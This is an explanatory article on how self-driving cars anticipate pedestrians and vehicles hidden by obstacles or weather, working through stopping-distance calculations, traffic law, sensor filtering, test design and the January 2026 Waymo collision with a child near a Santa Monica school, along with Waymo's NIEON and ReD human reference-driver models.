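# How self-driving cars anticipate road users they cannot yet see, and how this is tested

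## Why a car must plan for people it cannot see

A self-driving car scans its surroundings with cameras, radar and often lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Software turns the readings into a list of nearby vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians, predicts where each will go, and picks a speed and path that keep clear of them. The car repeats this cycle many times a second. If a cyclist is missing from the list, the car drives as though that part of the road were empty.

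The ego vehicle is the self-driving car whose decisions are being discussed. A hidden road user is a real pedestrian, cyclist or vehicle that the car's sensors do not yet detect, and emergence is the moment when that road user first becomes visible. The ego vehicle anticipates if it slows down or moves over before emergence because someone may be there, and it reacts if it starts braking or steering only afterwards. A car that reacts very fast can look careful, so it is useful to check whether a collision, method or test involved anticipation or reaction.

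*Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova, 2026) describes three collisions in which something blocked a driverless Waymo car's view of another road user. In October 2023, one of the cars hit a passenger car that a city bus had hidden at a San Francisco intersection. In February 2024, also in San Francisco, another struck a cyclist behind a delivery truck. In April 2024, in Phoenix, an SUV standing in the next lane hid a vehicle turning left across the Waymo car's path. The injuries were minor, and the reports include no finding of fault. The human drivers involved did not avoid the collisions either. Apple's 2023 report to California lists 11 occasions on which test drivers took over because something obstructed the sensors' view. The collision near a Santa Monica school in January 2026 also involved an obstructed view.

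### How a road user goes missing

The most obvious reason a car cannot see someone is occlusion, which occurs when an object such as a parked van, a building or a hill blocks a sensor's view. *Safe Driving in Occluded Environments* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2025) defines the occluded area as the part of the map around the car that no object occupies and the sensors cannot see. A hidden road user could be anywhere in this area, which changes as the car moves. The area also depends on the sensor and the size of the obstacle. *Occlusion aware sensor fusion for early crossing pedestrian detection* (Pálffy, Kooij and Gavrila, 2019) notes that a camera may still see a pedestrian's head above a small car, while a van hides the whole body.

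Fog, rain, snow and darkness reduce how far a car can see in all directions, and no obstacle marks where the unseen area begins. Radar works better in these conditions than cameras and lidar, according to Pálffy and colleagues. Even in clear air, every sensor has a limited range. A distant pedestrian fills only a few pixels of a camera image and returns only a few lidar points, so beyond some distance detection becomes unreliable.

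The sensors may also record a person well enough while the software fails to recognise the person, or does so and then loses track of them. *BeyondSight* (Papais et al., 2026) gives an example of the second failure. A driving model called SparseDrive detected a road user but lost track of them when another vehicle blocked its view. It then planned a path that crossed the one the road user went on to take.

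A car trained on a lot of driving may still not learn the right caution by itself. Nyberg and colleagues note that many prediction models output only the most likely future, in which nobody steps out, and often don't account for people who emerge from hidden areas. Wang and colleagues argue that systems that learn to turn sensor images directly into driving actions have a further problem. The object that should trigger braking is absent from the image, so the system cannot learn the link between the two. This argument is strongest where the person would be the only cue. A bus at a stop, for example, is in the image, so a system could in principle learn to slow down for it.

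### How fast is too fast for the view

The simplest response to limited sight is to drive no faster than the view allows. Suppose a car travels at speed v and needs a reaction time t before the brakes take hold. In that time it covers v·t. It then brakes at a constant deceleration a, which takes v/a seconds at an average speed of v/2, so the braking distance is v²/(2a). The car can stop within a distance d only if

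v·t + v²/(2a) ≤ d

Solving for the speed gives v ≤ a·(√(t² + 2d/a) − t).

If a pedestrian appears 10 m ahead on a dry road and the car brakes at 7 m/s², a hard emergency stop, the highest speed from which it can stop in time depends on its reaction time. With a reaction time of 0.5 s, the limit is 8.8 m/s, about 32 km/h. With 1.5 s, which is closer to a human driver's, it is 5.3 m/s, about 19 km/h. Even if the brakes took full effect the instant the pedestrian appeared, the limit would be only 43 km/h. To be able to stop within 10 m, a car travelling faster than that must slow down before the pedestrian comes into view.

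Slowing down a little beforehand helps even when it does not prevent the collision, because a pedestrian is more likely to survive a slower impact. If someone appears 10 m ahead of a car doing 50 km/h, and the car reacts in half a second, it travels almost 7 m before it begins to brake and reaches the person at about 44 km/h. If it had already slowed to 40 km/h, it would reach them at about 28 km/h. According to *Road users requiring extra care (204 to 225)*, a chapter of the Highway Code, the official British guide for road users, a car at 64 km/h will probably kill a pedestrian it hits, while at 32 km/h the chance of death is 1 in 20.

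Fog reduces the sight distance d, and wet asphalt reduces the deceleration a. Germany's road traffic regulations, the Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Straßenverkehrs-Ordnung (StVO)* (2013), forbid driving faster than 50 km/h when fog, snow or rain cuts visibility below 50 m, and conditions may require a lower speed. Wet roads at least double stopping distances, according to the Highway Code's *Driving in adverse weather conditions (226 to 237)*. Halving the deceleration to 3.5 m/s² is a slightly milder assumption, because it doubles only the braking part. With 50 m of visibility, a driver who reacts in 1.5 s can then stop from about 51 km/h, which is close to the German limit. With 20 m, the same driver must slow to 28 km/h, so keeping to the limit does not guarantee that a driver can stop in time in thick fog.

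| Distance in view | Deceleration | Highest speed, 0.5 s reaction | Highest speed, 1.5 s reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 7 m/s² (dry) | 32 km/h | 19 km/h |
| 20 m | 3.5 m/s² (wet) | 37 km/h | 28 km/h |
| 50 m | 7 m/s² (dry) | 83 km/h | 65 km/h |
| 50 m | 3.5 m/s² (wet) | 61 km/h | 51 km/h |
| 100 m | 3.5 m/s² (wet) | 89 km/h | 78 km/h |

The bottom row also applies to sensor range. If a car detects pedestrians reliably only up to 100 m, it should not exceed 89 km/h on a wet road, even in open country. All of these figures assume that the obstacle is stationary. An oncoming vehicle also travels along the visible stretch of road, so the German regulations require drivers on narrow roads to be able to stop within half of that stretch.

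### The assured clear distance, and the person who comes from the side

Traffic law has long contained the same idea. The 1968 United Nations Convention on Road Traffic requires a driver to be able to stop "within his range of forward vision and short of any foreseeable obstruction". Under the Highway Code's *General rules, techniques and advice for all drivers and riders*, drivers should keep to a speed at which they can stop well within the distance they can see to be clear. The usual name for this rule in American law is "assured clear distance ahead".

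In *Kerns v. Hale* (2023), the Ohio Court of Appeals set out the test that Ohio courts apply under the assured clear distance rule. A driver violates the rule if he hits something that was ahead in his path, was stationary or moving in the same direction, did not suddenly appear, and was reasonably discernible. The case concerned a driver who hit two men on a dark, wet evening in 2018. According to the crash report, they were walking in the roadway in his direction of travel. He estimated his speed at 50 to 55 miles per hour and thought he had braked for about 50 feet (15 m). Stopping from 50 miles per hour at 3.5 m/s² takes about 71 m, excluding reaction time. The appeals court did not decide whether he had broken the rule; it dismissed the appeal because the trial court had never addressed that claim.

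A child who runs out between parked cars fails this test on two counts, because the child is moving across the road and appears suddenly. The Ohio Supreme Court made this exception explicit in *Erdman v. Mestrovich* (1951), holding that a driver does not violate the rule when something enters his path and shortens the clear distance through no fault of his own. This is a reasonable way to assign blame after a crash, but it is incomplete as a rule for planning, because a lane can be clear for 200 m while someone stands half a step away from it behind a van. A driver who watches only the lane complies with the rule but can still hit that person if they step out.

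The car could measure d to the nearest place from which someone could step into its path, instead of to the end of the visible road, but applied strictly this rule would nearly halt traffic. As the car approaches a gap between parked vehicles, d shrinks towards zero. At 2 m from the gap, even with the half-second reaction time, the car could travel at only about 10 km/h, and on a street lined with parked cars there is always another gap. A planner can regain some speed by using reachable sets, the positions a road user could occupy by a given time, to calculate how long a person would need to get from the gap into the lane. Wang and colleagues still warn that avoiding every possible hidden road user in the worst case may be infeasible, or may make the car far too cautious to be useful. Both the UN convention and the German regulations also forbid drivers to hold up traffic by going slowly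 without good reason. So a car needs grounds for treating one gap differently from another.

### Four sources of evidence about unseen people

The most basic evidence about what could be hidden is the size and shape of the blocked area. A one-metre gap behind a van can hold a child but not a car, and a wall along the kerb leaves no room for anyone. Earlier observations also narrow the possibilities. If the sensors have watched both ends of a short hedge for ten seconds and nobody has gone behind it, anyone who comes out must have been there before the ten seconds began. A driver can also shrink the blocked area by moving. The Highway Code recommends dropping back behind large vehicles because a longer gap gives a better view ahead.

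A self-driving car can use the behaviour of visible road users to infer the presence of people whom they can see and it cannot. A car that stops before a pedestrian crossing, with no queue in front of it, has probably stopped for someone. The UN convention builds this inference into law by allowing a driver to overtake a vehicle stopped at a marked crossing only at a speed low enough to stop immediately if a pedestrian is on the crossing. The stopped vehicle often blocks the view as well, and a planner that treats it only as an obstacle ignores the evidence that someone may be crossing.

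The types of objects and places in a scene can also suggest that someone may be hidden nearby. Under the Highway Code's chapter on road users who need extra care, drivers should go slowly past bus and tram stops, where pedestrians may emerge suddenly, near schools, past a stationary school bus, and past parked ice cream vans, since "children are more interested in ice cream than traffic". A ball rolling into the road is a similar cue. An ice cream van and a plumber's van may have the same shape, but people behave differently around them. A car can use this difference only if its software can tell the two vans apart and associates ice cream vans with children. Features like these, which signal possible danger before any danger is visible, are called latent hazards.

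The remaining source of information is prior knowledge of the place and time. Lidar scans of a school entrance look much the same at the end of the school day and at midnight, but a car can use maps, records of earlier trips and a clock to distinguish the two situations before it turns into the street.

A planner can combine these sources using probability. Suppose, for illustration, that place and time suggest a 1% chance of a pedestrian on a given crossing, or odds of 1 to 99. Now suppose a car in the next lane stops there, which cars do 20 times as often when someone is crossing as when nobody is. The odds become 20 to 99, a chance of about 17%, even though the self-driving car still has not seen anybody. Multiplying the odds this way works only if the pieces of evidence are independent. "Near a school" and "three in the afternoon on a weekday" overlap with "children often cross here",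 and a system that counts each at full weight will brake for people who are not there.

### How experienced drivers use such cues

People do something similar, which psychologists call hazard perception. It is the only driving skill that research has consistently linked to crashes, according to *Exploring hazard anticipation and stress while driving*. Much of the evidence comes from tests in which people watch filmed traffic, often while a camera tracks their eyes. According to the review in *Game-based situation awareness training for child and adult cyclists*, experienced drivers look at more of the cues to a hazard than novices do, and look at them sooner and for longer. Novices have particular trouble with latent hazards, and children often miss a vehicle hidden by a bend or a row of parked cars.

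According to *Self-explaining roads*, drivers learn the regularities of road scenes and so come to expect hazards in certain places. It reviews an experiment by Borowsky and colleagues in which all drivers looked at the conspicuous objects in films of traffic, but only experienced drivers also looked at inconspicuous things that mattered for driving. Experienced drivers also adjusted their scanning to the type of road, while novices tended to scan every road the same way.

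Looking for hazards is only part of the skill. Many video studies found that young novices spotted hazards about as quickly as experienced drivers, but other studies found that novices took longer to respond after spotting them. *Effects of hazard types on drivers’ risk rating and hazard response* links this delay to how risky a driver judges the hazard to be. That finding is the more useful one for self-driving cars, because their software may detect every parked van on the street and still not infer that someone could come out from behind one.

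Even experienced drivers are an imperfect benchmark for anticipating hidden hazards. *Analysis of hazard perception characteristics based on driving behavior* found that drivers were less able to perceive the danger from vehicles and pedestrians when the hazard was covert than when it was visible. It also found that how people drove was a better measure of their skill in covert scenarios, which is a reason to be careful with results based only on watching films.

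### Sensing around an obstacle

A car may be able to detect a person behind a van instead of inferring that someone could be there. Radar can sometimes pick up a weak echo from a hidden pedestrian because its signal bounces off neighbouring cars or passes under the van. Roadside units and other cars can also send messages about what they detect from their own positions, though Wang and colleagues caution that these messages cannot resolve every occlusion. When either method works, the car adds the hidden person to its list of detected road users and can plan for them. Otherwise, it has to rely on inference.

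An empty sensor reading is weaker evidence that nobody is there when a vehicle blocks the view. Pálffy and colleagues built a filter, a program that keeps a running probability that a pedestrian is present, and gave it an expected number of detections per scan, λ, for each sensor and each area. For the camera, they set λ to 1 in open view and to 0 behind a van. Under the Poisson distribution they use for counts, a scan without any detection multiplies the odds of a pedestrian at a given spot by e^(−λ). An empty camera scan therefore cuts the odds to about 37% of their previous value in the open and leaves them unchanged behind the van. For radar, with λ at 1.5 in the open and 0.3 behind a vehicle, an empty scan cuts the odds to about 22% and 74%. A filter that ignores occlusion applies the open-view factor everywhere, so each empty camera scan lowers its estimated probability of a pedestrian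 behind the van, even though the camera cannot see there.

The occlusion-aware filter was tested on 83 staged recordings in which a pedestrian stepped out from behind a parked car or van. In the scenes with cars, it reached 80% confidence 0.3 s earlier than the camera alone, and 0.12 s earlier than a filter that combined the same two sensors but ignored occlusion. At 30 km/h, a car travels 2.5 m in 0.3 s, about a quarter of the distance in the 10 m example. Every recording contained a pedestrian, so the test cannot show how often the filter would raise its estimate beside a parked vehicle with nobody behind it.

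### How researchers score a method

A false alarm is a prediction of a hidden road user where there is none. Two standard measures account for false alarms and missed road users. Precision is the share of a method's alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of the hidden road users present for which it raises an alarm. Suppose 10 of 1,000 parked vans have a pedestrian behind them. A method that raises 50 alarms and finds 8 of the pedestrians has a recall of 80% and a precision of 16%. A method that never raises an alarm is correct for 990 of the vans but has a recall of zero, so plain accuracy is nearly useless for events this rare.

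A false alarm is not necessarily a driving mistake. If there is a 5% chance that a child is behind a van, slowing down may be right every time, even though nobody will be there 19 times out of 20. For a method that outputs probabilities, a fairer test than counting false alarms is to check whether people are present in about 5% of the places where it predicted a 5% chance.

Tests also differ in whether the method controls the car. In an open-loop test, researchers run a model on recorded data and score its output, which cannot alter the recording. The SparseDrive example is an open-loop test. The planned path crossed the hidden road user's later recorded track, but no car followed the plan. Such tests are cheap and use real traffic, but they cannot show what would have happened if the car had slowed down two seconds earlier, because its sensors would then have had a different view of the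 street. In a closed-loop test, the model drives on a track or in a simulator such as CARLA, which Wang and colleagues used, and its actions change the scene. However, pedestrians in a simulator behave as someone programmed them to.

Closed-loop tests can mislead if somebody steps out from behind a van in every run, because a car that brakes for all vans then gets a perfect score. The test set also needs runs in which the van hides nobody. Counting collisions is not enough either, because a car moving at a modest speed can avoid many of them by reacting quickly. To detect anticipation, a tester has to record the car's speed at the moment the person emerges and compare it with the car's speed on the same stretch of road without the van.

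## The Santa Monica school collision of January 2026

On Friday, 23 January 2026, a driverless car run by Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, hit a nine-year-old girl near Grant Elementary School in Santa Monica, California. She suffered minor injuries. Investigators have since published the car's speed as it approached her, and there were many signs that children were nearby before she came into view, so it is possible to examine whether the car anticipated her or only reacted.

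### What happened on 24th Street

The fullest public account is a preliminary summary from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), released on 3 March, draws on video from a school surveillance camera and from the car.

The car, a Jaguar I-Pace, had just dropped off a passenger on Pearl Street, at the stop sign in front of the school. It turned left onto 24th Street with no one inside and drove north. Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane for the stop sign at Pearl Street. The girl got out of the fifth vehicle through the right rear door, went towards its front, and crossed quickly through the gap between it and the Chevrolet Suburban ahead. The Waymo car was travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h). It braked but hit her near its front-right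 headlight, and stopped almost immediately. She fell, then walked to the east kerb. The weather was clear and the road dry.

The Waymo car approached from the head of the queue, so it had to pass the Suburban, a large SUV, before it reached the gap. The Suburban was therefore between the car and the girl until she stepped out beyond its rear corner. If each of the four vehicles ahead of hers took up about 6.5 m, the car drove beside stopped traffic for about 26 m, which takes more than three seconds at 17 mph.

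The speed limit at the point of impact was 25 mph (40 km/h). The collision happened in a school zone, about 40 feet (12 m) past the end of a stricter zone with a limit of 15 mph (24 km/h). College Towns' *Waymo Hits a Kid Walking to School*, written before the NTSB published the location, wrongly applies the 15 mph limit to the collision. The NTSB gives only one speed, 17 mph when the car braked, so it is unclear whether the car was speeding a moment earlier. If it had held a steady 17 mph, it broke the lower limit before leaving the stricter zone. But it had recently turned a corner and may still have been gaining speed. A gentle acceleration of about 0.7 m/s² would have taken it from 15 mph at the end of that zone to 17 mph by the time it braked.

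Accounts of the morning also differ about the SUV. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety and can order recalls, opened its own investigation on 28 January. Its opening notice, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), describes the child running out from behind a double-parked SUV, while the NTSB describes the SUV as waiting in a queue. The NTSB's description is probably better because it worked from video, whereas NHTSA wrote its notice on the day Waymo filed its required report. NHTSA also mentions several double-parked vehicles nearby, so there may well have been both a queue and double-parked vehicles.

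The distinction affects what a driver should have expected. Someone who double-parks outside a school is probably letting a child out. People queuing at a stop sign normally stay in their cars, though at drop-off time a parent may let a child out rather than wait.

Police put the collision at about 7:40 a.m., according to Fox 2 Detroit's *Waymo vehicle hits child in Santa Monica*, while the NTSB puts it at about 8:30. NHTSA says it happened during normal drop-off hours. Police called it a "non-injury collision", but Waymo reported minor injuries to NHTSA. The NTSB says the girl herself reported minor injuries and did not need medical transport.

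### What the car could have known

Every kind of evidence about unseen people was available on 24th Street. The car had stopped in front of a school moments before to let its passenger out, and it was drop-off time. NHTSA lists other children, a crossing guard and double-parked vehicles in the area. The street's layout was also a warning, because a child can fit through the gaps in a line of stopped vehicles, and this line included an SUV tall enough to hide one.

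These cues are not independent, since children, a crossing guard and a line of stopped cars tend to appear together at school drop-off. The guard is also ambiguous evidence, because a guard's presence means that children are crossing but suggests that they are using the crosswalk. According to the police, the girl crossed outside the crosswalk and away from the guard. Even so, there are probably few places in a city where a child is more likely to step into the road.

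It is not publicly known whether Waymo's software used any of this. The car's speed of 17 mph in a 25 mph zone could reflect caution, or it could equally be the speed that any car reaches there after turning out of Pearl Street. College Towns' writer visited on a quiet Saturday, found stop signs about 50 yards (46 m) apart around the school, and judged that a reasonable driver could go no faster than about 20 mph. Waymo could help distinguish the two explanations by publishing the speed of the same model, running the same software, at the same spot on a Sunday, but it has not done so.

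NHTSA is investigating whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given the nearby school, the hour, and the presence of young pedestrians and other vulnerable road users. The agency expects to examine how Waymo's system is meant to behave in and around school zones at pick-up and drop-off times, including whether it keeps to posted speed limits. It will also examine what the car did after the impact.

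### Waymo's comparison with a human driver

Waymo gave its account on 28 January in a blog post, *A commitment to transparency and road safety*. It said the girl "suddenly entered the roadway from behind a tall SUV" and the car detected her as soon as she began to emerge. According to Waymo, the car braked hard, slowing from about 17 mph to under 6 mph (10 km/h) before it touched her. Using its model of a fully attentive human driver, Waymo estimated that such a driver would have hit her at about 14 mph (23 km/h) in the same situation.

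If those figures are right, the difference matters a great deal to the child. Kinetic energy rises with the square of speed, so a car has more than five times as much at 14 mph as at 6 mph. Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, made the same case at a Senate hearing soon afterwards, saying the system "would have reacted faster" than an attentive human, according to ABC7 News' *Tesla, Waymo defend autonomous vehicle safety as Congress weighs federal standards*.

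Both speeds in the comparison come from Waymo. The NTSB confirms the 17 mph and the braking but gives no speed at impact. The 14 mph figure comes from a model, and The Robot Report noted that it is difficult to verify because the company had not released video.

The comparison also starts late, because it puts the modelled human in the Waymo car's position, at the Waymo car's speed, and then measures who brakes sooner. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, argues in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* that the right comparison is with a careful and competent driver who adjusts to the risks apparent in the scene. He says Waymo's model leaves out any caution a driver should have taken before the child became visible, and writes that a child appearing from among double-parked vehicles at drop-off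 is "not an exotic, unexpected event".

In Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026), Koopman said that such a driver would have avoided the panic stop by driving differently in the chaos of drop-off or by taking another route. He pointed out that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records. In the same article, Missy Cummings, a former senior safety adviser at NHTSA who now heads a robotics centre at George Mason University, called on Waymo to release the video, partly to show what the child was doing before she emerged.

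Koopman concedes in a footnote that nobody outside the company knows whether the car had adapted its behaviour. He reasons that a company will tell the most favourable story it can, so it deserves no credit for caution it has not claimed. That is a fair way to judge a press statement, but the company's silence is weak evidence about what the software did.

His careful driver is also not typical. Billy Riggs, who directs an autonomous-vehicle initiative at the University of San Francisco, said in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* that Waymo's cars obey the speed limit, unlike many people in school zones, and that the collision would have been much more severe at a higher speed. Some local parents agreed. Leonora Camner of Santa Monica Families for Safe Streets named distracted and speeding human drivers as the most persistent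 threat to children, according to Santa Monica Next's *Waymo Says Autonomous System Reduced Impact Speed in Santa Monica Crash* (2026). The Teamsters union, which also objects to robotaxis because they threaten its members' jobs, called on the state to suspend Waymo's permit.

So Waymo may have done better than most drivers who pass that school but worse than a careful one. Neither Koopman nor Cummings estimated how much slower a careful driver would have gone, but Waymo's own figures are enough for a rough estimate.

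### How much slower would have been enough

Suppose that the car braked at a constant deceleration a over a distance s before it reached the girl. If it began at speed v, its speed at impact u follows from

u² = v² − 2as

With v at 17 mph and u at 6 mph, 2as is 17² − 6² = 253 mph². A car that began braking at the same place, equally hard, would have stopped before reaching her if it had been going slower than √253, or about 15.9 mph. That is about 1 mph slower than the car was going. This result does not depend on how hard the car braked, because the deceleration cancels out. Since Waymo says "under" 6 mph, the true threshold may be a little higher.

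The same equation gives a rough estimate of how much earlier Waymo's car braked than the human driver in Waymo's model. Braking from 17 to 6 mph at 7 m/s², the hard emergency stop assumed earlier, takes 3.6 m and 0.7 s. Braking from 17 to 14 mph at the same rate takes only 1.3 m, so a human braking just as hard must have started 2.3 m closer to the girl. A car at 17 mph covers that distance in 0.3 s. If both brake more gently, at 5 m/s², the delay is about 0.4 s. Waymo's blog post does not give the delay, and some of the difference in impact speed could come from the human pressing the brake less firmly.

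The table below combines the two calculations to show what the slower-reacting driver would have gained by approaching at a lower speed. It assumes 7 m/s² throughout.

| Approach speed | Speed at impact, braking where the Waymo car did | Speed at impact, braking 0.3 s later |
|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 19 mph | 25 mph |
| 20 mph | 12 mph | 18 mph |
| 17 mph | 6 mph | 14 mph |
| 15 mph | stops in time | 11 mph |
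| 13 mph | stops in time | 6 mph |
| 12 mph | stops in time | 2 mph |
| 11 mph | stops in time | stops in time |

A human with the modelled reaction who approached at 13 mph (21 km/h) would have hit the girl at 6 mph, as the Waymo car did, and one who approached at 11 mph (18 km/h) would have missed her. In this one scene, reacting 0.3 s faster had the same effect as approaching about 4 mph slower. Koopman's driver needs only human reflexes and a willingness to pass the queue at roughly 11 or 12 mph. Driving the 26 m beside the stopped vehicles at 12 mph instead of 17 takes about a second and a half longer.

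The table also supports Riggs. At the posted limit of 25 mph, a car with Waymo's reaction time would still have hit the girl at 19 mph, and a human driver would barely have begun to brake. If the Waymo car had driven at the limit because it could react quickly, the harm from the higher speed would have far outweighed the benefit.

These figures are approximate because they don't account for the moment real brakes take to reach full force. A slower car covers less ground in that moment, so the table makes slower approaches look slightly worse than they are.

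The table's larger omission is the girl's timing. It keeps her in one place and changes only the car, but a car approaching at another speed would have been somewhere else when she ran out. If the Waymo car had left the stricter school zone at the same time and kept to 15 mph, it would have been about a metre farther back when it needed to brake. The girl had also almost crossed its path, since she came from its left and it hit her near its right headlight. At an assumed running speed of 3 m/s, another 0.2 s would have taken her 60 cm further, perhaps clear of the car. A car doing 25 mph might have passed the gap before she ran out, and she might have seen a slower car coming and waited.

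Nobody can therefore say with confidence that driving at 15 mph would have kept this child from being knocked down. That does not make 25 mph a sensible choice, since a driver cannot know when a child will run. The argument for slowing down has to rest on all the moments when she might have stepped out. Across those moments, a slower car can stop in time more often and hits more gently when it cannot.

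### Where the investigations stand

The NTSB summary is preliminary and assigns no fault. The board has yet to determine a probable cause, and it intends to issue safety recommendations once it has. In local coverage, Newton's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* reported that the board had concluded the car "did not behave recklessly" and that the system had responded within its programmed capabilities, but the summary contains neither conclusion.

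NHTSA's investigation also appears to be open. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal, mentioned the January probe but gave no outcome when the agency began a separate inquiry into Waymo cars passing stopped school buses in November 2026.

Evidence that would show whether the car anticipated someone it could not yet see probably exists. NHTSA sent Waymo a list of detailed requests, several of which concern the seconds before the girl appeared. The agency asked for video of the 30 seconds before contact, synchronised with the car's planned paths, its predictions of other road users' movements, and its speed and acceleration. An investigator could use these to see whether the car had slowed for the queue or planned for anyone to come out of it.

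NHTSA also asked how Waymo maps school zones and decides which speed limit applies, how its cars recognise children and groups of children, and what relevant changes it has made to the design or expects to make within 120 days. Waymo has replied, but the answers are blank in the public copy of its response.

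## Waymo's reference driver as a human yardstick

Waymo's statement that an attentive human would have hit the girl in Santa Monica at 14 mph is based on a simulation. In such a simulation, engineers take a recorded or reconstructed traffic scene, replace the self-driving car's software with a mathematical model of a human driver, called a reference driver, and calculate what happens.

A reference driver is useful because fatal crashes are so rare that a company must drive an enormous number of miles before it can compare its record with that of human drivers. The drivers in real crashes are also a poor standard, because some were drunk, drowsy or distracted. A reference driver represents someone sober and attentive, and follows the same rules in every scene.

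The moment when the model takes over affects what the comparison tests. In the Santa Monica comparison, the modelled human started at the Waymo car's speed, so only its reaction was tested. If the model had taken over ten seconds earlier, it would have had to set its own speed past the stopped vehicles, and the comparison would have tested anticipation too.

### NIEON, the attentive driver of 2022

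Waymo (2022) introduced a reference driver called NIEON, short for non-impaired driver with eyes on the conflict. A conflict here is a situation where someone must brake or swerve urgently to avoid a crash. Waymo acknowledged that no real person is so consistently attentive.

The first part of NIEON calculates when the driver responds. The driver starts with an expectation, for example that the car ahead will keep moving, and then sees something that contradicts it. Analysts mark when the contradicting evidence begins and when it is complete, and a statistical model fitted to real crashes and near-crashes converts that interval into a response time. NIEON does not use a fixed reaction time because people respond sooner when a situation worsens quickly. The second part carries out the manoeuvre, which can include braking and swerving. When NIEON brakes, its deceleration rises by 30 m/s² each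 second to a maximum of 8.3 m/s², which it reaches in just over a quarter of a second.

In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues tested NIEON, Waymo's model of a sober, watchful human driver, on fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017. An outside engineering firm reconstructed the crashes, and Waymo simulated them with its software in place of one of the drivers. In 16 simulations, the software had to brake or swerve hard because someone else acted suddenly. It prevented 12 of those collisions, and NIEON prevented 10. The software cut the risk of serious injury by 93%, and NIEON cut it by 84%.

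Scanlon and colleagues state that NIEON is given the Waymo car's speed and path up to the start of each conflict, so the model does not set its own approach speed. They separate "conflict avoidance", which includes keeping to the speed limit and managing occlusions, from "collision avoidance", the emergency manoeuvre once a conflict has started. They say the best drivers are good at both, but the study measures only collision avoidance.

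By the earlier estimates for Santa Monica, both drivers would have stopped in time from 11 mph, so, oddly, the comparison would have shown no advantage for a car that had slowed down enough for the school.

### Which model produced the 14 mph figure

Waymo attributed the figure to "our peer-reviewed model" without naming it. The model was very probably NIEON, because the newer model was still under review in January 2026 and its journal accepted it only in May. Scanlon and colleagues (2026) formally published their NIEON study only in April, through the engineering society SAE, but the response-time method behind NIEON had appeared in the journal *Accident Analysis & Prevention* in 2024. Koopman also thought that Waymo's public position looked like NIEON's approach.

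If the modelled human was NIEON, NIEON's braking curve gives a better estimate of the human's delay than the constant braking assumed earlier. Along that curve, a car slowing from 17 mph takes 2.1 m to reach 14 mph and 4.1 m to reach 6 mph. If the Waymo car braked in the same way, the modelled human started braking about 1.9 m later, or a quarter of a second at 17 mph. That delay could explain the entire difference between 14 and 6 mph.

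### How ReD works

The newer model comes from Delft University of Technology and Waymo, which employs four of the paper's seven authors. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026) presents it in *Nature Communications*. Waymo calls the model ReD, for Reference Driver, and uses it to assess how well its cars avoid crashes. Unlike NIEON, which works out one response and carries it through, ReD can revise its response as the scene develops.

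ReD builds on active inference, a neuroscience theory that living things perceive and act to keep surprise low over time. An observation is surprising if it differs from what the creature expects and prefers. A driver expects and prefers to stay in lane, keep moving and not hit anything. When an oncoming car swerves across the line, the driver foresees a crash and looks for a plan that leads to an unsurprising outcome instead.

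The model repeats its calculation every 0.2 s. Each calculation starts with a belief, a probability distribution over things the driver cannot observe directly, such as another vehicle's exact position and speed. ReD represents the belief as 75 samples, each a different guess. It updates the samples using the angle the vehicle takes up in the driver's view and the rate at which that angle grows, which psychologists call looming. The modelled driver perceives no growth below a certain rate, so a distant car can begin braking unnoticed.

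ReD then projects the samples up to six seconds ahead with some random variation. It favours futures in which the other vehicle obeys the rules, because a driver who planned for every physically possible swerve could hardly use a two-way road. Once the vehicle breaks a rule, ReD drops this preference and includes any movement the vehicle could physically make.

The next step is to check the current plan. ReD compares the expected result with the best result possible and treats the shortfall, ε, as surprise. It adds this to a running total:

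E(now) = E(before) + λ·ε

The constant λ sets how fast surprise builds up. While the accumulated surprise is below 1, the driver keeps the plan and extends it by one step. When it reaches 1, the driver discards the plan and searches for a new one.

To choose among plans, ReD calculates each one's expected free energy G and picks the lowest:

G = −Σ (pragmatic value + epistemic value)

The sum runs over the 30 time steps of the plan. Pragmatic value measures how well the expected observations match the driver's preferences, which are to hold the desired speed, stay in lane, use the controls gently, keep a safe margin and not collide. Epistemic value measures how much the driver expects to learn, so a plan can score higher because it gives a better view. The search runs for ten rounds. It starts with 100 random plans, keeps the best ten and generates new ones around them.

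In one simulation, ReD follows a car at 15 m/s (54 km/h) with a gap of 1.5 s when the car ahead brakes hard. The modelled driver needs 0.6 s to perceive the braking and another 0.6 s for surprise to reach the threshold. Moving the foot to the brake takes 0.2 s more, so its car starts to slow 1.4 s after the one in front.

### How closely it matches people

Schumann and colleagues compared ReD with human data in three kinds of conflict. They adjusted 13 of ReD's parameters by hand to fit the first two kinds and kept the same values for the third.

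| Conflict | Human data | Simulations | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car ahead brakes hard | Pooled studies of brake response times, plus two sets of recorded real driving | 896 | Response times and braking force follow the human trends |
| An oncoming car enters the lane | 21 or 22 drivers per variant in a simulator in Leeds | 64 per variant | ReD usually escapes or collides in the same variants as people |
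| A car turns right into the lane without yielding | 26 drivers per variant in a simulator in Guelph, Canada | 96 per variant | Median response times generally within 0.2 s of the human ones |

In the hardest Leeds variant, the oncoming car headed towards the participant at an intermediate angle. Most participants hit it, apparently because they could not tell whether it would return to its lane, and ReD hit it in 82.3% of runs. When ReD could consider ten times as many plans, the figure fell to 51.6%. Removing the random variation from ReD's predictions eliminated collisions in the Leeds scenarios, but ReD then no longer behaved like the human drivers.

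The third conflict is the best evidence for the model, because nobody had tuned it on that data. Like the participants, ReD avoided most collisions when the turning car started from a standstill and often crashed when the car never stopped. But ReD varies less than real drivers. About a tenth of participants in the harder variant crashed without any noticeable reaction, perhaps from distraction, which ReD does not model.

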